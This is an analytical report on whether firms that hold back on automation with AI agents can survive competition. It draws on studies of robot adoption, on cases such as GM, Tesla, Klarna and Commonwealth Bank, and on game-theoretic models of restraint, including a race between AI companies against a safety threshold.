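Customers may not pay more for a more capable model. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. The Financial Times article quoted by Willison reports that Anthropic's best model struggled to attract users as cheaper tools thrived, even while the company's total revenue rose by more than a third in two months. The company with the best model may therefore not have the most profit to reinvest. A profitable company can also keep its customers without the best model if it controls the software they already work in.

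A developer that restrains itself may lose its lead in revenue or in capability first, depending on what it restrains. If it sells only tool-like AI but still uses agents in its own research, it may lose customers who want agents and the revenue they bring, though its capability could keep growing. If it restrains its research but sells the agents it already has, its revenue may hold up until a rival's models become noticeably better. Either way, losing one lead eventually threatens the other, because revenue pays for research and research produces what the company sells.

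The OECD finds that competition among model developers has so far been strong. The number of developers offering the best available quality for a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and most stayed in that group for only a few months. Its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about half each year. The OECD still expects the risk of lasting dominance to grow, because a handful of companies control most of the chips and cloud computing that developers need.

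A firm that only buys AI is safer than one that builds it. When a supplier improves its agents, every insurer that uses them can get the improvement at about the same time. An insurer that has held back can buy the same model as its rival whenever it chooses, and at a lower price each year if prices keep falling. If prices continued to halve each year, waiting two years would cut the price of a given quality of AI by three quarters. The saving on handling a whole claim could be much smaller because, according to the OECD, agents use far more computing per task than earlier AI did.

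The buyer cannot get its rival's experience so easily. It still has to connect the agents to its records, reorganise its staff and learn which claims need a person, and some of the customers it lost may not come back. An insurer could do much of this work before giving up human review, for instance by running the agents on past claims and comparing their decisions with its handlers'. Suppliers could also undermine the buyer's advantage by offering their best models only to selected customers, a practice that the OECD warns would favour large established firms. A restrained insurer would then fall behind because it lacked access, and could not catch up just by dropping its restraint.

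## What happens to firms that automate less than their rivals

A firm that automates less than its rivals may survive or fail, depending on how much higher costs hurt a firm in its market. An insurer that keeps its claims handlers, for example, may earn a little less every year and stay in business, or it may lose so many customers that it has to close.

### The selection argument

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian explained how a market can favour efficient methods even if no manager knows which ones they are. Firms try different things, sometimes at random. Those that earn more than they spend survive and attract imitators, and the others close. If agents are cheaper than people, the same process could remove firms that limit their use of agents, however good their managers' reasons.

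In Alchian's account, a firm survives by making a profit, even if it could have made a larger one. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter modeled this kind of selection formally in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Firms in their models follow routines. Profitable firms reinvest and grow, while those with poor results shrink or look for a better routine, often by copying a rival. In such a model, a firm that automated less than its rivals would probably lose market share slowly, or give up its restraint, long before it closed.

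Selection works quickly only if rivals pass their savings on to customers. If a competing insurer saves $7 on each claim and pays it to shareholders, the restrained insurer loses nothing. Customers must also be willing to switch, and many drivers renew their policies without comparing prices. Finally, the firm must depend on outside lenders or investors. A bank can refuse to renew a loan and shareholders can replace a chief executive, but a family that owns a debt-free firm can accept low profits for as long as it likes.

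AI may itself make it harder for less competitive firms to survive. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), AI systems that search, compare and recommend products make it easier to find a better offer, and cheaper automation lets new firms enter. A driver whose AI assistant checks every insurer at renewal would no longer stay with the same one out of habit. The OECD adds that biased rankings could instead steer customers towards particular suppliers.

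### Firms without robots

Some of the best evidence comes from industrial robots, because economists have measured what happened to competitors of the firms that bought them. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo studied 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015 in *Competing with Robots* (2020). The 598 firms that bought robots employed about a fifth of the workers. Their value added (the value of their output minus the cost of the inputs they bought) grew by about 20% more than that of other firms in the same industry and area with similar starting size and productivity. Among exporters, buying robots was also associated with lower prices.

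The researchers then calculated how far each firm's sales overlapped with those of robot buyers. With larger firms weighted more heavily, every 10 percentage points of overlap was associated with a 2.5% fall in employment and a 2.1% fall in value added over the five years. The value-added estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss. At 20 points, the average level of adoption in the sample, the losses would be about 5% of jobs and 4% of value added, or less than 1% of value added a year. The study covered only firms active throughout the period, so it leaves out any that closed.

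*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. When robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half, firms without robots lost about 10% of their jobs and 11% to 13% of their output. The researchers found what they call "weak" evidence that more of these firms closed. The losses were not statistically significant when the researchers instead measured automation by the number of robots in each industry.

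Firms that keep their customers may still earn less from them. *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms* (2019) examined six European countries between 2004 and 2013. Robots raised productivity most at firms that were already the most productive, and these firms increased their markups, the gap between price and cost. Markups tended to fall at less profitable firms in the same industries.

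### Why adopters were different to begin with

A simple comparison of adopters with other firms would exaggerate how much firms lose by not automating, because strong firms are more likely to automate. The *Online Appendix for "Competing with Robots"* by Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo reports that 12 of the 21 manufacturers in France with more than 5,000 workers bought robots, compared with 37 of the 34,280 with ten workers or fewer. Adjusting for size and earlier productivity removes part of this bias, but not the part that arises if firms buy robots because they already expect to grow.

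To estimate adopters' gains, Koch and colleagues compared each firm with its own past and used traits such as sales growth and productivity to predict how likely it was to buy robots. They then gave more weight to firms whose decision to buy or not was unlikely given those traits, so that buyers and non-buyers resembled each other. After these adjustments, robots still raised output by almost 25% within four years. The researchers also tested whether firms that would buy robots four years later were already growing unusually fast, and found no significant sign of it after the same adjustments.

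The pattern for AI is less consistent. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that listed American companies that adopted OpenAI's business products tended to have higher revenue per employee beforehand. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier productivity did not predict AI use in American factories.

These studies mostly describe firms that could not afford the technology, had no use for it or were slow to adopt it. A firm that could run agents well but chooses not to probably starts with better managers and higher profits than the average non-adopter, so it can survive a larger disadvantage. It may also give up more, because the best-run firms seem to gain most from automation.

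### Generative AI and the firms that do without it

The closest study of generative AI's effect on non-adopters concerns people who sell stock images. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) examines a large online platform that began accepting labelled AI images in December 2022. For legal reasons, the platform still banned them in some categories, such as images containing brand names. Those categories served as a comparison group, with the same platform and customers but no AI competition.

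Where the platform allowed AI, the number of active sellers rose by 88% and total image sales by 39%. The number of sellers working without AI fell by about 23%, and their sales fell substantially. Some of them may have adopted AI rather than quit, as Stanford Graduate School of Business notes some sellers did. The platform charges the same price for every image, so AI sellers could not undercut their rivals, but they offered more images, more variety and, on the researchers' measure, slightly better quality. Competition can therefore drive out sellers who don't adopt AI even without price cuts.

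The losses varied widely between types of image. AI took over small niche markets almost completely. In markets for pictures of people, sellers of AI and human-made images both survived, perhaps because an image of a person needs a signed release, which is harder to obtain for an AI-generated likeness. Insurance claims handling is more like the market for those pictures if the law or the customer requires a named person to make the decision.

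Much of the competition on the platform came from new sellers. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) likewise found that generative AI led more small firms to start up in China. So even if two established insurers both hold back on automation, they might still face a newcomer that never employed claims handlers.

Large companies show no comparable losses so far. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used transcripts of earnings calls to identify which of 13,331 listed firms had deployed AI. They matched 1,296 adopters with similar firms in the same sector that had not reported sustained use. Before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, adopters' revenue grew 1.75 percentage points a year more slowly than that of the matched firms. From then until the end of 2025, the two groups' revenue growth did not differ significantly. If adopters had been taking many customers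 from the matched firms, adopters' revenue should have grown faster. But some of the matched firms may have used AI without mentioning it to investors.

Surveys also suggest that the penalty for automating less was small as of early 2026. People Matters reports that, in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, 89% of firms saw no measurable effect of AI on labour productivity over the previous three years.

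This evidence mostly predates the widespread use of agents. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, analysed data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of AI models. Responses in which a model used outside software, their measure of agent use, rose from 8.5% of the text processed in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later. Companies whose share prices moved more closely with agent use later advertised fewer jobs, but this does not show whether companies without agents lost business. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes directly testing whether firms with little exposure to AI do worse when rivals in the same industry and province have more, but has so far run its methods only on simulated firms.

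### Inefficient firms that survive

Most industries contain firms that are far less efficient than their best competitors. Economist Chad Syverson's review *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Plants also keep much of their advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next.

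Some of this gap comes from how productivity is measured, since a furniture maker that uses more labour may be making better chairs. But Syverson's earlier research on ready-mixed concrete, a nearly uniform product, shows that how easily customers can switch suppliers also matters. Concrete hardens too quickly to travel far, so builders depend on nearby plants. Where plants stood close together, giving builders more choice, the least efficient plants were rarer and productivity varied less.

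Firms that adopt a new technology early can be less efficient than their rivals for a while. Economists call a dip in performance followed by an improvement a *productivity J-curve*. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found one in US Census Bureau data on manufacturers. Factories were 1.33% less productive than otherwise similar ones for each standard deviation of extra AI use in 2021.

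To better isolate the effect of using AI, the researchers compared factories whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with those whose managers did not. This raised the estimated loss to about 44%, but the estimate applies only to hesitant adopters, which used AI because they had the expertise and made up about 3% of the sample. A loss that large is doubtful, because factories with AI expertise may differ in other ways. Older factories lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

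Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years, although this comparison includes only firms that survived. They used AI that predated today's language models, for tasks such as forecasting sales or inspecting products. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that, among large American companies up to 2025, those in the early stages of adoption were 1% to 3% less profitable than non-adopters, while those that had built AI deeply into their business were about 6% more profitable. This may be because more profitable companies can afford deeper adoption.

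### When waiting pays

A firm that waits can avoid part of the dip by learning from others' mistakes. It can see which kinds of claim went wrong at other firms and hire people who have already set up agents there. It also pays less if the technology is getting cheaper.

In the insurers' first game, switching to agents was worth $2 million a year to each firm. Suppose installing the agents and retraining staff costs $10 million today, this cost falls by 30% a year, and the interest rate is 5%. Waiting a year then saves $3.5 million ($3 million on the installation and $0.5 million in interest), which is more than the $2 million the insurer gives up. After one year the cost is $7 million, and waiting another year still saves $2.45 million. After two years the cost is $4.9 million and waiting would save only $1.7 million, so the insurer should switch. If its rival were taking enough customers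 to make switching worth $4 million a year, the insurer should switch at once.

Such a delay is ordinary self-interest, so an insurer that holds back on principle loses nothing during those two years. This period is shorter if installation costs fall slowly, which is likely for work such as retraining staff, or if departing customers never return. The insurer also has to keep enough money to cover its own dip when it automates, which it may be unable to do if it waits until its profits have gone.

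Managers may stop waiting sooner than this arithmetic justifies. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment within a Bank of Italy survey in which manufacturers installed or upgraded robots after learning that they were behind their competitors.

### How long a restrained firm could last

Suppose a restrained firm earns $5 of profit on every $100 of revenue and has reserves equal to 20% of a year's revenue. Its rivals adopt agents, cut their costs and pass some or all of the saving on to customers. The restrained firm matches their prices to keep its customers, so its profit falls by the full amount of the price cut. Once it starts making losses, it covers them from its reserves.

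| Rivals' cost advantage, as a share of the firm's original revenue | Rivals pass on half | Rivals pass on everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Stays profitable | Stays profitable |
| 5% | Stays profitable | Breaks even |
| 8% | Stays profitable | 6.7 years |
| 15% | 8 years | 2 years |
| 30% | 2 years | 10 months |

Human review of claims would fall near the top of this table. If an insurer pays out $70 of every $100 in premiums as claims, a $7 check on every $900 claim costs it about 54 cents per $100 in premiums, which it can afford indefinitely. A translation agency is in a much worse position. If wages take $60 of every $100 it earns and agents would halve them, rivals that use agents save $30 on the same work.

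The table omits customers who switch anyway, perhaps because a rival pays claims faster. If a fifth of the firm's costs are fixed, losing a tenth of its sales, roughly the Spanish estimate, would cut its profit from $5 to $2.60 even without a price cut. The firm's cost disadvantage may also grow as AI improves. If it starts at zero and rises one percentage point a year, and rivals pass on all their savings, the firm stays profitable for five years and runs out of reserves after about eleven. If it rises three points a year, the reserves run out after about five.

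However, many of the factories in Syverson's data survive even though, by this calculation, they should have closed within months. This is partly because customers value something other than price or have no convenient alternative. A restrained firm could last longer than the table suggests for the same reasons, especially if some customers want a person to decide their case.

Investors may end a firm's restraint while the firm is still profitable. If the firm has an 8% cost disadvantage and its rivals pass half of their savings on to customers, its profit falls from $5 to $1. A buyer who took over the firm and brought in agents could earn $9, so shareholders would have a strong reason to sell.

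## Firms that held back or reversed automation

Studies of thousands of firms can measure what happens to those that automate less, but they seldom record the reason, which determines whether a case is evidence about restraint. A company shows restraint when it turns down agents it could profit from. Removing machines because they do not work only limits its losses, and the company will probably try again when better ones appear. A company may also bring back some staff while leaving most of the automation running, which the press tends to call a reversal.

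A case tests whether restraint can survive competition only if the company gave up a real gain. None of the four well-known cases below clearly meets this condition.

| Company | What it did | Main reason | What this amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota, compared with General Motors | Relied on teams of workers more than on advanced robots | Better cars at lower cost | Ordinary self-interest |
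| Tesla | Removed some of the automation from Model 3 assembly | It slowed production | Retreat from technology that failed |
| Klarna | Promised customers that they could always reach a person | Poor service | Partial return |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Cancelled 45 job cuts | A faulty assessment, which a union challenged | Partial return under outside pressure |

### General Motors and Toyota

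In 1979, a small Japanese car cost $1,500 less to make than a similar American one, according to a course project on GM's automation hosted by the University of Texas at Austin. Many American car executives blamed labour costs and concluded that machines could close the gap. GM spent the most, under a chairman, Roger Smith, who believed that leading in technology would keep the company ahead. Its spending between 1980 and 1987 was $42 billion according to the project, while Tuck School of Business' *Why Smart Executives Fail* gives a figure of nearly $45 billion. Only part of this went on robots. Assembly Magazine describes a $40 billion programme that also included new factories in several countries and modern paint systems.

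GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit cost $500 million and opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles. A course project's *Results* page describes robots that smashed cars, sprayed paint everywhere and damaged one another. Computers monitored the line but produced more data than workers could read in time to adjust the robots. Many of GM's high-technology plants ran below capacity for a year or more after they opened.

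In 1984, Toyota and GM began NUMMI, a joint venture in which Toyota managed a factory in Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years earlier. Toyota simplified the job categories, organised the workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a problem, instead of automating the plant heavily as GM did at Hamtramck. The project's *Failure Reasons* page credits these changes with the plant's productivity. This comparison is better than most because Toyota was working in a building where GM's own management had failed.

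Toyota's methods produced better cars for less money, so it was not exercising restraint. Ford and Chrysler, GM's American rivals, were not either. They automated more cautiously than GM because they were close to bankruptcy and could not match its spending, according to the project's *Ford's Approach* page. The page adds that GM's haste was itself damaging, because managers and workers had too little time to master the machines.

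GM's market share fell from 48% to 36% during Smith's tenure, but automation was not the only cause. Japanese carmakers already had a large cost advantage in 1979, before most of the spending began. GM also struggled to adopt Toyota's methods even after seeing them firsthand in Fremont, which suggests that it was badly managed and might have wasted the money on something else had it not automated.

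Trade policy also complicates the comparison. Autoblog's *This is How Toyota Taught GM How To Build Cars* explains that Japan agreed in 1981 to limit its car exports to the United States, at first to 1.68 million a year. The limit raised the price of Japanese cars, which should have helped GM, but it also encouraged Japanese companies to build cars in America.

GM's machines cost more than they saved, which corresponds to a negative *g* in the insurers' game. The case therefore shows that a company can automate heavily and still fall behind its rivals, but not what happens to a company that refuses automation that works.

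### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla planned to automate most of the production of the Model 3, the first car it tried to build in large numbers. SupplyChainBrain reported that the company missed its target of 2,500 cars a week in the first quarter of 2018. In April, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that robots had slowed production and that the excessive automation was his mistake. *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018) describes how the company turned back to human workers. Tesla also removed a complex network of conveyor belts that had never worked properly.

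This retreat carried little competitive risk. BloombergQuint's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3* quotes Max Warburton, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, who had criticised Tesla's plan a month earlier. He said that many companies had tried to automate final assembly and that it did not work. If he was right, Tesla was returning to the industry's normal practice, and no rival had a fully automated line with which to undercut it.

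Tesla's retreat from automation may even have been profitable. Its executives told investors that reducing automation would increase gross margin (Morris, 2018, *Highly Automated Tesla Model 3 Production Ramp Just Too Highly Automated*). Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla was aiming to build 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of June, and Tesla later announced that it had built 5,031 in the last week of that month. However, it had also added an assembly line in a large tent beside the factory, so the increase does not show how much removing machines contributed.

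Tesla removed the robots that held it back but kept most of its automation. In a letter to shareholders quoted by Teslarati, it said that automation had been very successful in the vast majority of Model 3 production, including body welding and general assembly, and gave it much of the credit for the car's quality. Tesla had reason to reassure shareholders after missing its targets, and its praise for general assembly is hard to reconcile with Musk's admission, but the company was plainly not giving up on robots.

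Tesla's trouble came 33 years after Hamtramck opened. A task can evidently remain hard to automate for decades, which protects firms that leave it to people, but they lose that protection if machines become able to do it.

### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. By that August, Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 700 employees and had cut the average time to resolve a query from 11 minutes to two, according to the Irish Examiner's *Klarna says AI chatbots led to layoffs*. The company had stopped hiring for more than a year while it concentrated on AI.

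In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that this had lowered quality. He promised that customers would always be able to speak to a person. The plan was much narrower than the retreat from AI that many reports described. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) describes a pilot with two new agents working remotely on flexible hours. Klarna hoped that such workers would eventually replace the "few thousand" human agents it employed through outside contractors, so they would not be taking over the chatbot's work.

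Those contractors also suggest that people were still doing much of the work. The chatbot handled two thirds of inquiries but did the work of only about 800 agents. Even if just 2,000 people handled the remaining third, each of their inquiries would have taken about five times as much labour as one the chatbot handled. This estimate is rough, since the contractors may have had other duties, but it is consistent with AI taking the simple questions and leaving the difficult ones to people. A company can therefore automate most of its customer contacts while people still do most of the work.

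Klarna has since expanded its use of AI. In November 2025, it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). Its quarterly customer service and operations costs had still risen from $42 million to $50 million over the year. This is consistent with the claimed savings because Klarna's active users had grown by 32%. Had costs grown at the same rate, they would have reached about $55 million.

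The pattern was similar in the second quarter of 2026.

| | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $823 million | $1,042 million |
| Active customers | 111 million | 120 million |
| Customer service and operations costs | $51 million | $58 million |
| These costs as a share of revenue | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| These costs per active customer | 46 cents | 48 cents |

The figures come from Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), except for the last two rows, which are derived from them. Offering a human option has not caused a jump in costs, and exchange-rate changes may explain most of the small rise in cost per customer. But Klarna does not separate spending on people from spending on AI, so the accounts cannot show what the option costs.

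Staffing figures are just as hard to interpret. Klarna had about 3,000 employees in May 2025, and Siemiatkowski expected about 2,500 a year later. In February 2026, he still put the number at 3,000 and expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030, as Fortune (2026) reported. He planned no layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, it would fall below 2,000 in two years, so his forecast allows for considerable hiring. By May 2026, the workforce was half its size at the start of 2022, according to City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter*. These counts exclude outside contractors, who did much of the customer service work, so they do not show how many people answer Klarna's customers.

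The evidence on quality is also thin. Klarna says customers are as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle complicated questions. Both accounts could be true if the assistant mostly receives easy questions. Klarna made its boldest claims while preparing for a stock market listing, and Leggett also wondered whether it had presented its savings with the listing in mind.

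Klarna (2026) reported 122 million active customers in the third quarter of 2026, 7% more than a year earlier, and revenue of just over $1 billion, up 12%. It lost $65 million, $30 million less than in the same quarter of 2025. None of this can be credited to the human option, because Klarna was also growing through partnerships with large payment companies and by lending more for expensive purchases. Klarna was not falling behind more automated rivals when it made its promise, since it had been one of the first companies to work with OpenAI.

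The promise may not raise Klarna's oversight level. Customers who ask for a person get one, but the assistant still answers everyone else without human review. Klarna is also giving AI more autonomy elsewhere. Its *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a waiting list, opened in November 2026, for an assistant that finds and buys products for customers.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

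In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to handle incoming calls. Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025) reports that the Finance Sector Union put the total at 90. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

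Even the bank's own figure looks too small to justify the cuts. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 calls for each of the 45 jobs, and each call would have had to last about 50 minutes to fill a full-time week. The bank may have expected the bot to save time in other ways, but it soon stopped defending its calculation.

The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank cancelled the 45 job cuts and called its decision an error. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The affected employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

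The union could challenge the bank because its members answered the phones and could see whether calls were falling. Customers or a rival bank would have had no easy way to check. The tribunal also gave the union a way to press its case without waiting for the bank to lose business. This pressure saved particular jobs but did not stop the bank from automating. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* quotes the union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, warning that the fight was far from over.

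In July 2026, Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) extended the use of an AI agent, which connects customers to the right kind of support, beyond its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. The bank cut 176 technology and engineering jobs the same month, according to iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*. It cut more technology jobs in September. These cuts may have had causes other than AI.

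Rival banks did not follow its example either. National Australia Bank announced in October 2026 that it would cut 2,500 staff (*NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'*, Information Age, 2026). A month later, a parliamentary inquiry called in the heads of the country's four largest banks over thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring (*Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts*, The Queenslander, 2026). Saving 45 jobs was too small a change to noticeably affect Commonwealth Bank's costs or market share, so the case cannot show whether a bank that kept many more people would have fallen behind.

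### Why these cases cannot settle the question

None of the four firms is a clear case of restraint on principle. Klarna's promise comes closest, but Siemiatkowski defended it as good for the brand. It would be clearer evidence of principle if Klarna kept paying people once AI could handle the difficult questions equally well for less money. Commonwealth Bank kept the 45 workers because it was under pressure, and Toyota and Tesla did what they thought would improve their cars or increase production.

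The cases are better evidence that managers can overestimate the savings from automation. GM, Tesla and Commonwealth Bank each acted on expected gains that proved smaller or nonexistent. A firm therefore cannot assume that rivals who automate are profiting from it. This strengthens the case for waiting, but only while the technology is weak. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank were both expanding their use of AI agents within about 18 months of their supposed reversals.

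Four famous cases are also a poor sample. Suppose 100 companies automate their customer service and ten later bring people back. If newspapers cover eight of those ten but only two of the other 90, 80% of the stories will be about reversals, although only 10% of the companies reversed. The GM case has a similar bias because Tuck's account comes from a study of why executives fail, which would not have included a carmaker whose robots worked well.

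Companies that hold back are even harder to find. An insurer that never lets agents decide claims, for example, has no launch or reversed layoffs to announce. Few outsiders will ask why if it does well. If it closes after eight years of slightly higher costs, reporters will probably blame its prices or debts, and there may be no record that it turned down agents that worked.

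## When rivals can see and answer each other's moves

Two insurers that compete for many years can each show restraint only as long as the other does. Whether this keeps both restrained depends on how much they value future profits and how soon they discover a breach.

### The threat of answering a breach

In the insurers' prisoner's dilemma, an insurer that deploys alone earns $12 million a year while its rival earns $6 million. Each earns $10 million if both hold back and $8 million if both deploy. Suppose each follows a *grim trigger* strategy, holding back until it sees the other deploy and then deploying forever. An insurer that deploys first earns $2 million more in the first year than it would have if both had kept holding back, and $2 million less in every later year.

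A firm's *discount factor*, δ, is the value it puts today on a dollar that it will receive one period later. High interest rates lower it, and so does the chance that the rivalry will soon end. Holding back forever is worth 10/(1 − δ), while breaching is worth 12 + 8δ/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore pays if

δ ≥ (12 − 10)/(12 − 8) = 0.5

An insurer would have to value next year's dollar at less than 50 cents before it gained by breaching.

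If the rival takes *L* months to notice, the breaching firm earns at the higher rate throughout, and the condition becomes δ^*L* ≥ 0.5, where δ is now the monthly factor. At a monthly factor of 0.99, a dollar a year from now is worth 89 cents today, and restraint holds if the lag is no more than about 69 months. At 0.95, the limit is just over 13 months. A firm might use the lower factor if it sees a 4% chance each month that new technology will end the rivalry.

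These figures overstate how stable restraint is, because they assume profits never change. If agents save more in wages, a firm gains more from a breach and loses less from the punishment, since the firms also earn more when both deploy.

| Yearly wage saving from agents | Lone deployer | Both deploy | δ^*L* must be at least | Longest lag at 0.99 | Longest lag at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 12 | 8 | 0.5 | 69 months | 13.5 months |
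| $2 million | 13 | 9 | 0.75 | 29 months | 5.6 months |
| $2.5 million | 13.5 | 9.5 | 0.875 | 13 months | 2.6 months |
| $3 million | 14 | 10 | 1 | None | None |

An insurer that expects the saving to reach $3 million in a few years also knows that restraint will collapse then, so it has less to lose by breaching now.

A breaching firm may also expect its rival to forgive it rather than carry out the threat, since once both have deployed, each would earn more if they went back to restraint. A shorter punishment can still be enough. If a breach takes a year to notice and the monthly factor is 0.99, 14 months of mutual deployment would make the breach unprofitable. But in a game of chicken, a firm that carries out the threat cuts its own profit from 6 to 5, and its rival knows this.

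The breaching firm may also keep part of its lead after its rival responds. If the customers it won let it make $9.5 million a year instead of $8 million, the longest lag at 0.99 falls from 69 months to 22. If it still makes $10 million or more, the threat of a response doesn't deter it.

Firms can misread each other too. An insurer that sees its rival paying claims faster may not know whether the rival has dropped human review or hired more handlers. If it wrongly concludes that the rival has dropped review in 2% of months, a grim trigger ends restraint after about four years on average, even though nobody has cheated. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) prove that the players' patience and the precision of their monitoring jointly limit how strong the incentive to cooperate can be.

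A firm also cannot be sure how patient its rival is. Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, work out when grim triggers can sustain full cooperation despite this uncertainty. In the insurers' game, with a one-year lag and a monthly discount factor of 0.99, holding back is the better choice if there is at least a 13% chance that the rival is patient and using the same strategy. This is because the loss from a year of being exploited is small compared with the gain from many years of mutual restraint. But if each firm expects the other to deploy from the start, both will deploy, no matter how patient they are.

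### A race against a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) replace the fixed payoffs with a race in which profits and dangers grow as two AI companies advance. Each company chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its *capability* is the sum of its past progress. The companies can change speed at any moment, unlike those in Gan's model.

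The *safety threshold* is the highest level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It advances at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than the companies' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, a disaster can permanently end both companies' profits, and the disaster rate may rise with the distance from the threshold.

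Company *i* earns profit at the rate exp(α*Aᵢ* − β*Aⱼ*), where *Aᵢ* is its own capability and *Aⱼ* is its rival's. Its own progress raises the profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. The companies discount future profits at rate *r*.

If both companies *pace*, they stay exactly at the threshold and move at speed *g*. For each unit of current profit, this is worth

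1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

If both race, they move ever further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the growing danger as an *effective hazard*, *H*, the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. Racing is then worth

1/(*r* − (α − β) + *H*)

Pacing is worth more than racing if *H* exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β), the profit growth the companies give up by slowing down together. A second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down alone. It is higher because the rival keeps advancing and taking the leader's profit.

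In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1.0 | No | Yes |

The model does not fix the unit of time. If the unit is ten years, profits grow by about 10% a year when both companies race and 5% when both pace. The cutoffs are then disaster rates of 5% and 10% a year.

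### Why low risk rules out restraint

Below the lower cutoff, the companies are in a version of deadlock. A company that races always sets the frontier itself, so whatever its rival does, it faces the same danger as in a mutual race and earns at least as much. It can therefore guarantee itself at least the value of a mutual race. When that is more than pacing offers, no promise or threat will persuade it to pace forever. Even a grim trigger, the threat to race forever after any defection, fails because the company would rather be in a mutual race than pace.

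The risk in this region can be high by ordinary standards. With ten-year units, a disaster rate of 4% a year falls below the cutoff, even though it amounts to a one in three chance of disaster over a decade. The companies accept this risk because they would lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if companies also counted the losses to society.

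### Why the race can continue when both would rather slow down

At an effective hazard of 0.9, each company gets 0.4 if both pace and 0.3448 if both race. Both would be 16% better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone.

Suppose the leader is at the threshold and its rival is 0.1 units behind, which is one year of racing if a unit takes ten years. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, the rival catches up in two years. During that time the leader's profit does not change, because its own progress adds exactly as much as the rival's progress takes away. Whether slowing down was worthwhile depends on what the rival does next.

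| What the leader does | What the rival does | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down and keeps pacing | Catches up, then paces | 0.3699 |
| Slows down, then races once level | Races throughout | 0.3396 |
| Races from the start | Races throughout | 0.3448 |

Fudenberg and Koh give the last two values, and the first follows from their formulas. Slowing down lowers the leader's payoff by 1.5% if the rival never paces and raises it by 7% if the rival does. On these figures, the leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 17% chance that its rival will pace after catching up. This is a stag hunt in which modest trust would be enough for both companies to slow down. If they lack that trust and both race from the threshold, a disaster becomes more likely than not within about six and a half years.

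Above the upper cutoff, racing is so dangerous that a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival will never slow down. Only a leader can gain this way. A company that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival keeps advancing the frontier.

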